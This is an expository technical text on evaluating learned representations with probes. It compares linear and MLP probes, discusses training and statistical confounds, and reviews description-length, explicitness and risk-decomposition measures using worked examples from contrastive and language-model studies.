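Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, came across a particularly clear sign of incomplete training. One of their methods produced twice as many features as the baseline, so they gave the baseline's linear probe two copies of every feature to even out the number of weights. The copies contain nothing new, yet accuracy improved. They suggest that duplication changed how the optimisation proceeds, and a short calculation supports this. With weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ on the two copies, the class score is

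$$w_1^\top z + w_2^\top z = (w_1 + w_2)^\top z,$$

so only the sum of the weights matters. Both copies have the same gradient $g$. At learning rate $\eta$, a step of gradient descent changes each set of weights by $-\eta g$ and the sum by $-2\eta g$, just as if the learning rate had doubled. Duplication also weakens a penalty on squared weights. Splitting a weight vector $w$ evenly between the copies halves the penalty, from $\lVert w\rVert^2$ to $2\lVert w/2\rVert^2 = \lVert w\rVert^2/2$. An improvement from either effect means that the original settings were not the best ones for the linear probe.

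The scale of the features matters for a similar reason. If two features are equally informative but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 0.01, the second needs a weight 100 times as large and its gradient is 100 times smaller, so gradient descent learns to use it about 10,000 times more slowly. Standardising the features (shifting and scaling each to mean 0 and variance 1 on the training items) removes this difference in speed. This may partly explain why rescaling helped the masked encoders in Marks and colleagues' comparison.

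The best learning rate can differ a lot between probes and between encoders, so equally tuned probes may need different settings. Garrido, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, used a base learning rate of 0.25 for linear probes on VICReg features and 1.4 on a close variant. A fair comparison tries the same number of learning rates and penalties for each probe, selects the best on the validation data, and trains both probes until the validation loss stops improving. Two linear probes that start from different weights should then end at nearly the same loss, and if they don't, at least one has not finished training.

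Garrido and colleagues' results suggest that linear scores can be quite stable once the probes are tuned. They trained one set of linear probes on frozen features and another while the encoder was still training, and the accuracies differed by at most 0.25 points. The encoder's settings had a larger effect. Retuning SimCLR, including its temperature and learning rate, raised linear accuracy on ImageNet from 66.3 to 68.6 percent with the projection head unchanged. That gain is larger than AMDIM's ImageNet gap, so comparing gaps between two training methods also requires well-tuned encoders.

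### Hidden layers that are too narrow

An MLP probe is not always the larger of the two. With 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, the linear probe has

$$2{,}048 \times 1{,}000 + 1{,}000 \approx 2.05 \text{ million}$$

weights and constants. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units has

$$(2{,}048 \times 256 + 256) + (256 \times 1{,}000 + 1{,}000) \approx 0.78 \text{ million}.$$

The MLP computes all 1,000 class scores from 256 hidden values, so its scores can vary in at most 256 independent directions, while the linear probe's can vary in up to 1,000. The two families overlap, but most of the MLPs have no linear equivalent, and some linear probes have no equivalent among these MLPs. Even a perfectly trained MLP can therefore do worse than a linear probe. For the same reason, a small positive gap may understate the benefit of the nonlinearity.

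Removing the relu from the MLP probe separates the two effects. What remains is a linear probe squeezed through the same number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_2(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2\right)$$

Write $a_{\text{squeezed}}$ for its accuracy. The gap then splits into two parts:

$$a_{\text{MLP}} - a_{\text{lin}} = \left(a_{\text{MLP}} - a_{\text{squeezed}}\right) + \left(a_{\text{squeezed}} - a_{\text{lin}}\right)$$

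The gap between the small MLP and the linear probe is the gain from the relu minus the loss from the narrow layer. Suppose the linear probe scores 70 percent, a linear probe squeezed through the narrow layer scores 67 and the MLP scores 69. The reported gap would be −1 point, although the relu adds 2. On Hewitt and Liang's real tags, squeezing the linear probe through 10 dimensions lowers its score by 0.2 points, and adding the relu raises it by the same amount, so the gap between the small MLP and the ordinary linear probe is zero.

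Reducing a representation's dimensions can also create a need for a nonlinear probe. Hernandez and Andreas reduced ELMo's first-layer vectors to a few dimensions before applying an MLP, and five were enough to come within 5 points of the best accuracy on part-of-speech tags. Linear probes did slightly worse in a supplementary experiment, so Hernandez and Andreas infer that the tags have a low-dimensional but nonlinear encoding. On the full vectors, however, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was 0.1 points behind the MLP. Separating 45 tags with linear boundaries is hard in five dimensions, so the need for an MLP may come mostly from the reduction.

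### Gaps within the range of chance

A test set is a sample, so even equally good probes would show some gap by chance. A probe with accuracy $a$ (as a fraction) on $n$ test images has a standard error of $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n}$. At 62 percent accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, this is about 0.22 percentage points. If two such probes were tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 0.3 points. By that standard, AMDIM's gap of 0.4 points under stronger augmentation could easily be chance.

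But that calculation ignores the fact that both probes classify the same images. They mostly succeed and fail together, and only the images on which exactly one of them is right affect the gap. Let $b$ be the number that only the MLP gets right and $c$ the number that only the linear probe gets right. The gap is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

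As an illustration, take $b = 1{,}350$ and $c = 1{,}150$. The gap is 200 images, or 0.4 points, and the standard error is only 0.1 points. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no results, uses the ratio

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{200^2}{2{,}500} = 16.$$

If the probes were equally accurate, the ratio would exceed 3.84 about 5 percent of the time, so a ratio of 16 is strong evidence of a difference. With $b = 10{,}100$ and $c = 9{,}900$, the gap is still 0.4 points, but the ratio is only 2. Readers cannot distinguish these cases from the two accuracies alone, which is a good reason for papers to publish $b$ and $c$ or the predictions for each image.

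A paired test on one encoder accounts only for variation from the choice of test images. Training the encoder from a different random start would give different features, and often a different accuracy. Minderer and colleagues trained encoders from three random starts each and found standard errors of 0.02 to 0.38 points for linear accuracy on ImageNet. These are standard errors of a three-run average, so the standard deviation of single runs was $\sqrt{3}$ times larger, up to about 0.7 points. None of the encoders used InfoNCE, but variation of that size could reorder some rows of AMDIM's ablation table.

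Some of this variation cancels in the gap because both probes use the same features, so it is better to calculate the gap for each encoder first and then look at how the gaps vary. Averaging the linear and MLP accuracies separately and combining their errors as if they were independent usually overstates the gap's uncertainty.

Repeating only the probing can have the opposite effect. Steier compared two parts of one network's features over 30 repetitions of cross-validation, each with a different random split. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size, gave a p-value of about 0.000000002. This is the lowest value the two-sided test can give for 30 pairs, and it means that the same part did better every time. All the repetitions used the same 2,000 molecules and the same trained network, so they are not 30 independent experiments. They show convincingly that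 the split did not matter, but they don't show how a retrained network would behave.

### Labels and names

Relabelling can remove a gap, as it did for the Othello-playing network, where linear probes failed to classify stones as black or white but succeeded in classifying them as the current player's or the opponent's. The choice of a numerical label can also determine whether there is a gap. Suppose the features are the cosine and sine of an object's direction, with all directions equally likely. A linear probe that predicts the angle as a number between −180 and 180 degrees has an $R^2$ of only 0.61, because two nearly identical directions can have numbers at opposite ends of the scale. An MLP probe can come close to 1. If the probes predict the cosine and sine instead, the linear probe is perfect and the gap disappears.

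When a linear probe fails, it helps to try other reasonable versions of the label. The experimenter can also divide the items by a second variable and fit a separate linear probe to each group. In the XOR example, the label depends only on the second feature among items with the same first feature (+1 or −1), so a linear probe for each group classifies every item correctly. If separate probes succeed where a single one fails, the experimenter learns which variable the label interacts with, which they could not learn from an MLP probe's score alone.

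The names of probes can also mislead. *Self-Supervised Learning by Curvature Alignment* (Ghojogh, Sepanj and Fieguth, 2025) reports a "linear evaluation" score of 76.5 percent on CIFAR-10 for the best version of its non-contrastive method. But it describes the classifier as a linear layer with one hidden layer and batch normalisation, which rescales values using batch averages, and does not mention a nonlinear function such as ReLU. If the classifier included one, the score is an MLP score; otherwise the trained classifier is still linear, because batch normalisation only shifts and scales values once training is over.

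Papers count a probe's layers differently. Hewitt and Liang's "MLP-2" has two hidden layers, while Hernandez and Andreas's "2-layer MLP" has one. Giving the probe's formula and width removes the ambiguity.

### Decodable and used

Even a real gap, or a real absence of one, shows only what a probe can recover from the features, not that any other computation uses that information. Hernandez and Andreas cite two 2021 studies which found that language models encode linguistic information even when it does not affect how well they perform a task.

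To test whether a network uses a label, the experimenter has to change the features and observe what happens. The first step is to find a direction $d$, a vector of length 1, along which the features encode the label. The second is to remove it:

$$z' = z - (d^\top z)\,d$$

The rest of the network then runs on $z'$ instead of $z$. If its output changes in the way you would expect from the label, and removing random directions has much less effect, the network was probably using the removed direction. Hernandez and Andreas found linear changes to the last layer of BERT that specifically damaged its handling of agreement in nouns and verbs, such as between a singular subject and its verb. Such effects are much better evidence of use than a probe's accuracy.

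The test is harder to interpret when removing one direction changes nothing. The removal can leave nonlinear traces of the label, as with Steier's residuals, and a later nonlinear layer may be able to use them.

Most contrastive encoders have no later layers that perform a recognisable task. In SimCLR, the only built-in component that takes the representation $z$ as input is the projection head, whose output is used to compute the similarity score. For such an encoder, a label is in use if changing it in $z$ changes the scores between views. Rotation is close to an example of decodable but unused information, because Chen and colleagues' MLPs could often recover it from $z$ but not from the head's output. Greyscale conversion remained decodable after the head and may influence the scores, but measuring how much would require an intervention.

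The information a contrastive score can use also depends on the function that computes the score. SimCLR's head has a hidden layer, so it could use label information that a linear probe on $z$ misses. CPC's score depends on $z$ only through $Wz$, where $W$ is a learned matrix, so moving $z$ along any direction $d$ with $Wd = 0$ does not change the score. An experimenter could therefore fit both probes to only the component of $z$ in the null space of $W$. CPC's score does not depend on that component, although the rest of $z$ may contain a second copy of whatever information the probes recover from it.

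Once researchers discard the head, only the classifier they add uses the representation. A classifier trained on SimCLR's $z$ may well come to rely on rotation, even though the head did not. CLIP, by contrast, still uses its comparison between image and caption vectors after training. That comparison picked out correct spatial relations more often than chance, although probes on the caption vectors found almost no information about them. An experimenter could remove from those vectors the few directions that the probes did find and repeat the test. If CLIP's accuracy did not fall, it would have to be relying on information about relations that the probes had missed.

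## Which probe to prefer, and measures that use many probes

Even with well-trained probes and good baselines, an experimenter has to decide which probe's accuracy to use as the measure of an encoder. Some researchers favour the linear probe, and others favour the most accurate probe they can train. Others avoid the choice by training many probes, on different amounts of data or with different capacities, and measuring how the loss changes.

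### The case for a linear probe

For Tschannen and colleagues, the purpose of learning features without labels is to let people solve later tasks with fewer labels. They object that a highly nonlinear probe, though it may be more accurate, "defeats the purpose of training transferable data efficient representations". If an encoder looks good only with a large MLP on top, its users need more labels to learn the nonlinear steps the encoder lacks.

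This is a good argument for features that a simple probe can use with few labels, but a weaker one for the usual benchmark, in which a linear probe trains on all of ImageNet's labels, about 1,300 per class. The benchmark score doesn't measure how many labels the probe needed. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* by Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) cites a finding by Hénaff and co-authors that linear-probe scores were largely uncorrelated with the accuracy reached when labels were scarce.

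### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues favour the strongest probe because it gives the tightest lower bound on mutual information. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether an accurate probe reveals structure in the features or has just learned the task, but Pimentel and colleagues argue that the two are the same in terms of information.

They put this into practice by training 50 MLPs for each estimate, with randomly chosen depths, widths and dropout rates, and keeping the one with the lowest validation loss. They used these probes to compare BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. The label $Y$ was the word's part of speech. If $Z$ is BERT's feature vector and $c(Z)$ is the fastText vector of the same word, BERT's gain is

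$$G = H(Y\mid c(Z)) - H(Y\mid Z).$$

The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's features determine the word and therefore its fastText vector, but the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the best probe on BERT's features left 0.36 bits of uncertainty and the best probe on fastText left 0.23, for a gain of −0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative values to limited training data. So even the best of 50 probes partly measures how easy the features are to learn from. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should work on defining "ease of extraction" instead of debating the size of probes.

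*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) also aims to estimate mutual information, but recommends using a control as well as the loss to choose the probe. It argues that a control made by randomising the labels, as Hewitt and Liang did, is equivalent to one made by randomising the features.

The strongest probe is the right choice for testing whether an encoder has discarded information, as in the rotation test on SimCLR. But its success gives little indication of how useful the features would be to someone with 20 labelled images.

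### Probes that do not depend on the coordinates

Lee and Kondor look for a principled way to allow some nonlinearity. They consider two networks that give identical outputs for every input and compute their output scores as weighted sums of their last hidden features. If the features and the weights span every available direction, an invertible linear map turns one network's features into the other's. If the output layers include constants, the map can also shift the features, which makes it affine.

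Since the two networks behave identically, a probe family that can read a property from one should be able to read it from the other. The family must therefore be stable under affine maps, meaning that if it contains the score function $f(z)$, it also contains $f(Az+b)$ for every invertible matrix $A$ and shift $b$. Lee and Kondor also require that the scores form a finite-dimensional linear space, so that every score is a weighted sum of functions from one finite list.

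With a single feature, the list $1, z, z^2$ meets both requirements, because

$$(az+b)^2 = a^2z^2 + 2abz + b^2$$

is again a weighted sum of the same three functions. The relu function does not. Each shifted copy $\mathrm{relu}(z+b)$ bends at a different point, and no finite list can produce all of them. This is why only polynomials up to a fixed degree pass.

It does not follow that MLP probes depend on the coordinates. The first layer of an MLP can absorb any affine map, so MLPs of a given width are stable too. They fail the other requirement, because the sum of two such MLPs generally needs a wider hidden layer. The compressed quadratic probes that Lee and Kondor use in practice don't form a linear space either, although they belong to one, the space of all quadratics. The simplest of them, with rank 1, has the form

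$$f(z) = \alpha\,(v_1^\top z + b_1)(v_2^\top z + b_2) + w^\top z + c,$$

which is a linear probe plus the product of two weighted sums. The theorem is therefore better read as a reason to limit a probe's capacity in a way that doesn't depend on the coordinates than as a case against MLPs.

In one experiment, Lee and Kondor fitted a quadratic probe that could use only 50 chosen products of features, then recoded the features with random affine maps and kept the same 50 products. The probe's average $R^2$ fell to −18.3, far worse than predicting the mean. A full quadratic probe, converted algebraically to the new coordinates, kept its original scores to about eleven decimal places.

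On synthetic tasks, the polynomial's degree affected probe performance as the theory predicts. When an XOR label was hidden in 64 features, a linear probe was right 50.1 percent of the time and a quadratic probe 100 percent. In a family of parity tasks that require degree $N$, polynomials of degree $N-1$ stayed at chance for every $N$ from 2 to 8, while those of degree $N$ scored at least 0.985.

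In the word-agreement task on language models, a probe with more capacity did worse. The probes had to tell whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using the scores of 30 linear probes on each word. Across three models, the full quadratic reached an AUROC of 0.819 to 0.872, compared with 0.901 to 0.955 for the rank-1 quadratic. The full quadratic had overfitted, since it scored at least 0.995 on its training data. However, agreement is by construction a product of two properties, which suits the rank-1 quadratic because it multiplies two weighted sums. These results don't show that it would beat an MLP on labels with a different structure.

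The symmetry argument also fits some contrastive encoders better than others. CPC's score is linear in the features, and Roeder and colleagues proved that two such models with identical predictions have linearly related features. SimCLR's $z$ passes through a nonlinear head, so two SimCLR encoders could produce the same similarity scores from features that are not linearly related.

### Counting the bits needed to learn a label

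The remaining measures replace a single accuracy with a summary of many probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the features. If a probe assigns probability $p$ to the correct label, transmitting that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits.

In their online code, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a probe and a training procedure. The sender transmits a small block of labels without using the features, at $\log_2 C$ bits each for $C$ classes. Both sides train the probe on this block and use it to encode the next, larger block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until the receiver has all $n$ labels. If the blocks end at items $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, the total is

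$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 C - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{j=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} \log_2 p_i(y_j\mid z_j),$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ items. A probe that learns quickly keeps the total low, because it encodes most of the labels cheaply.

Their variational code instead charges for the probe's weights directly:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log_2 p_\theta(y_j\mid z_j)$$

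Both sides agree beforehand on $\alpha$, a distribution over the weights $\theta$, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. Weights that have to be specified precisely take more bits to encode.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task and its control task with random tags. The probe was an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Layer 0 of ELMo holds word vectors that don't depend on the rest of the sentence.

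| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Online code, real tags (kilobits) | Online code, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags required 75 percent more bits to encode. The variational code, which also prunes unneeded units, reduced the hidden layers to 33 and 49 units for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed reversed the accuracy ranking of layers 1 and 2, while their code lengths remained clearly different.

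The two codes gave similar results here, but they don't always. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) prefers online codes, citing earlier work by Blier and Ollivier, who found that variational codes often give much looser estimates. Voita and Titov suspect that the particular variational method caused this. The online code is also easier to use, since it only requires retraining an ordinary probe on larger and larger subsets.

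An experimenter can compare a linear probe with an MLP by computing the online code length of each on the same features. An MLP that is two points more accurate after training on all the labels may still have the longer code if it predicts badly when trained on only a few.

### Counting the labels needed to reach a target

Code length depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney and colleagues show this with a curve $L(n)$, the expected loss on new items of a probe trained on $n$ labelled items. Averaged over random samples, the online code's length is the area under this curve up to the dataset's size. If the features leave some uncertainty about the label, this area grows without limit as the dataset grows. Features that let a probe learn quickly but leave it with a high final loss can therefore give a shorter code than other features on a small dataset but a longer one on a large dataset.

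Whitney and colleagues instead fix a target loss $\varepsilon$. Their sample complexity is the smallest number of labels with which the probe reaches the target, and their surplus description length (SDL) adds up the loss above the target along the way:

$$n_\varepsilon = \min\{n : L(n)\leq\varepsilon\}, \qquad \mathrm{SDL}_\varepsilon = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(n)-\varepsilon\big)$$

They tested both on MNIST digits with a target loss of 0.1 nats. The features came from a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a variational autoencoder (VAE, a type of generative network) trained on MNIST, or the raw pixels.

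| Features | Loss, 60 labels | Loss, 31,936 labels | Labels needed | Surplus description length (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 network | 0.88 | 0.05 | 3,395 | 261 |
| Pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 | 31,936 | 1,837 |
| VAE | 0.70 | 0.13 | more than 31,936 | more than 1,705 |

The VAE's features are the best of the three with 60 labels and the worst with 31,936. At 60 labels, sample complexity would not yet rank them, because no probe has reached the target loss. But the ranking still depends on the target. With a target loss of 0.7, the VAE would rank first, at about 60 labels. Whitney and colleagues suggest taking the target from the intended application or, for research benchmarks, from the loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs.

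Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, remove the need for a target. They developed their measure for fine-tuning language models, but the formula works for any learner trained step by step:

$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_{i-1}(y_i\mid x_i) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}$$

The sum is the online code with the model updated after every item, and $L_{\text{test}}$ is the final model's loss on new items. The difference estimates how much generalisable information the model learned from the labels. For probes, a low value can mean either that the features make the label obvious after a few examples or that the probe learns nothing from them, so its loss never improves. The final loss distinguishes the two cases.

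### Loss against the capacity of the probe

Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022), in *DCI-ES*, keep the data fixed and vary the probe. They train probes of increasing capacity $\kappa_1 < \dots < \kappa_T$, such as a linear probe followed by larger and larger MLPs, and plot the test losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_T$. Let $\ell_{\min}$ be the lowest of these losses and $m$ the position of the probe that reaches it. The area between the curve and this lowest loss is

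$$\mathrm{Area} = \sum_{t=2}^{m}\left(\frac{\ell_{t-1}+\ell_t}{2}-\ell_{\min}\right)(\kappa_t-\kappa_{t-1}),$$

and they define explicitness as

$$E = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Area}}{\frac{1}{2}(\kappa_T-\kappa_1)(\ell_{\text{base}}-\ell_{\text{best}})}.$$

Here $\ell_{\text{base}}$ is the loss of a simple baseline, such as always predicting the mean, and $\ell_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest loss one could hope for, such as 0. If the smallest probe does as well as any other, the area is 0 and $E = 1$.

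With only two probes, one linear and one MLP, the capacities cancel. For log loss in bits, with the label's entropy as the baseline and 0 as the best loss, the formula becomes

$$E = 1-\frac{\ell_{\text{lin}}-\ell_{\text{MLP}}}{H(Y)},$$

provided the MLP's loss is no higher than the linear probe's. Explicitness is then 1 minus the gap in bits as a share of the label's entropy. In the XOR example, the gap and the entropy are both 1 bit, so $E = 0$.

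Eastwood and colleagues measured explicitness on autoencoders, networks trained to compress an image and reconstruct it. The images show a robot arm and vary in seven known factors. Informativeness is 1 minus the lowest loss any of the probes reached.

| Number of features | Informativeness | Explicitness |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
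| 500 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Going from 10 to 100 features barely changes the best probe's performance, but brings small probes much closer to it. Explicitness can't replace informativeness, because it compares each encoder with its own best probe. The five-feature encoder therefore scores slightly higher than the ten-feature one, and features with no information at all would score a perfect 1. Explicitness also depends on the scale used for capacity. An MLP's capacity grows with the number of input features, so encoders of different widths don't share exactly the same scale.

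### Separating unusable features from too few labels

When a linear probe makes many errors, the class may not be linearly decodable, or the probe may have had too few labels to find the right weights. Dubois, Hashimoto and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning via Risk Decomposition*, separate these causes by splitting the probe's error into four parts:

$$R_{U,S} = \underbrace{R_{\Phi,\mathcal F}}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R_{A,\mathcal F}-R_{\Phi,\mathcal F}}_{\text{usability}} + \underbrace{R_{A,S}-R_{A,\mathcal F}}_{\text{probe generalisation}} + \underbrace{R_{U,S}-R_{A,S}}_{\text{encoder generalisation}}$$

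Each $R$ is the error rate in a different setting, from the most favourable to the one that researchers actually face.

| Error | Encoder | Linear probe | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R_{\Phi,\mathcal F}$ | Best possible for the architecture | Best possible | Training error of the same architecture trained with labels |
| $R_{A,\mathcal F}$ | Self-supervised, unlimited images | Best possible | Training error of the usual probe |
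| $R_{A,S}$ | Self-supervised, unlimited images | Limited labels | Error on images that the encoder trained on but the probe did not |
| $R_{U,S}$ | Self-supervised, limited images | Limited labels | Usual test error |

Apart from the label-trained network, all the estimates for one encoder use the same frozen features, so they don't require retraining the encoder. However, the encoder's training images must include the probe's training images.

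Dubois and colleagues applied this to 169 encoders on ImageNet. Usability error was once the largest source of error, but it fell steadily from 2016 to 2019, mostly because of contrastive learning. Since SimCLR, the largest source has been probe generalisation. Contrastive encoders had much lower usability error than generative ones such as masked autoencoders, and about the same as other methods that match views. Dubois and colleagues attribute this to the dot-product similarity that contrastive losses maximise. Adding a nonlinear projection head also improved usability. Most of these encoders came from other researchers and differ in several ways at once, so the comparisons don't prove what caused the differences.

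The analysis also found that more feature dimensions tend to make classes easier to separate linearly, but they also give the probe more weights to fit, which raises its generalisation error. A linear probe can therefore rank encoders differently depending on the number of labels. The table includes MSN, a method that matches a partly hidden view to a complete one.

| Encoder | All labels (%) | 1% of labels (%) | 3 labels per class (%) |
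|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 73.7 | 55.5 | 40.4 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 74.2 | 52.9 | 35.9 |
| CLIP, large vision transformer | 85.0 | 75.2 | 62.9 |
| MSN, large vision transformer | 79.9 | 74.9 | 69.8 |

Among the ResNets, DINO is 0.5 points more accurate than the contrastive MoCo v3 with all labels, but 4.5 points less accurate with three per class. CLIP also beats MSN with all labels but does worse when labels are scarce, so contrastive training doesn't guarantee an advantage with few labels. Changing the probe's input features can improve accuracy in that case. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, using 1,024 features from the encoder instead of 1,280 raised accuracy with three labels per class from 63.7 to 65.5 percent and lowered accuracy with all labels by 0.1 points.

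Usability error includes error from information that the encoder discarded, so it differs from the gap between linear and MLP probes. An experimenter could split an MLP probe's error in the same way and compare the two probes, but a large MLP can memorise its training labels, so its training error would poorly estimate its error with unlimited labels. Plotting test error against the number of labels is safer.

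### An invented example with equal gaps

Suppose two encoders, A and B, have the same 100,000 labelled images, and that encoder generalisation error is zero. Let $k$ be the number of labels in thousands, and suppose the probes' error rates in percent are:

| Encoder | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|
| A | $29 + 10/\sqrt{k}$ | $19 + 10/\sqrt{k}$ |
| B | $29 + 10/\sqrt{k}$ | $16 + 40/\sqrt{k}$ |

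The constant is the error that would remain with unlimited labels, and the other term is the probe's generalisation error. Encoder A might combine two prominent features in an XOR pattern that an MLP learns quickly, while encoder B spreads a more complicated pattern over many features.

| Encoder | Labels | Linear accuracy (%) | MLP accuracy (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
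| B | 100,000 | 70 | 80 | 10 |
| A | 1,000 | 61 | 71 | 10 |
| B | 1,000 | 61 | 44 | −17 |

With all the labels, neither probe distinguishes the encoders. With 1 percent of the labels, the MLP is still better than the linear probe on A but much worse on B. It outperforms the linear probe on B only above about 5,300 labels. To reach 75 percent accuracy, the MLP needs about 2,800 labels on A and 19,800 on B. With unlimited labels, the MLP would instead do better on B, approaching 84 percent accuracy compared with 81 percent on A.
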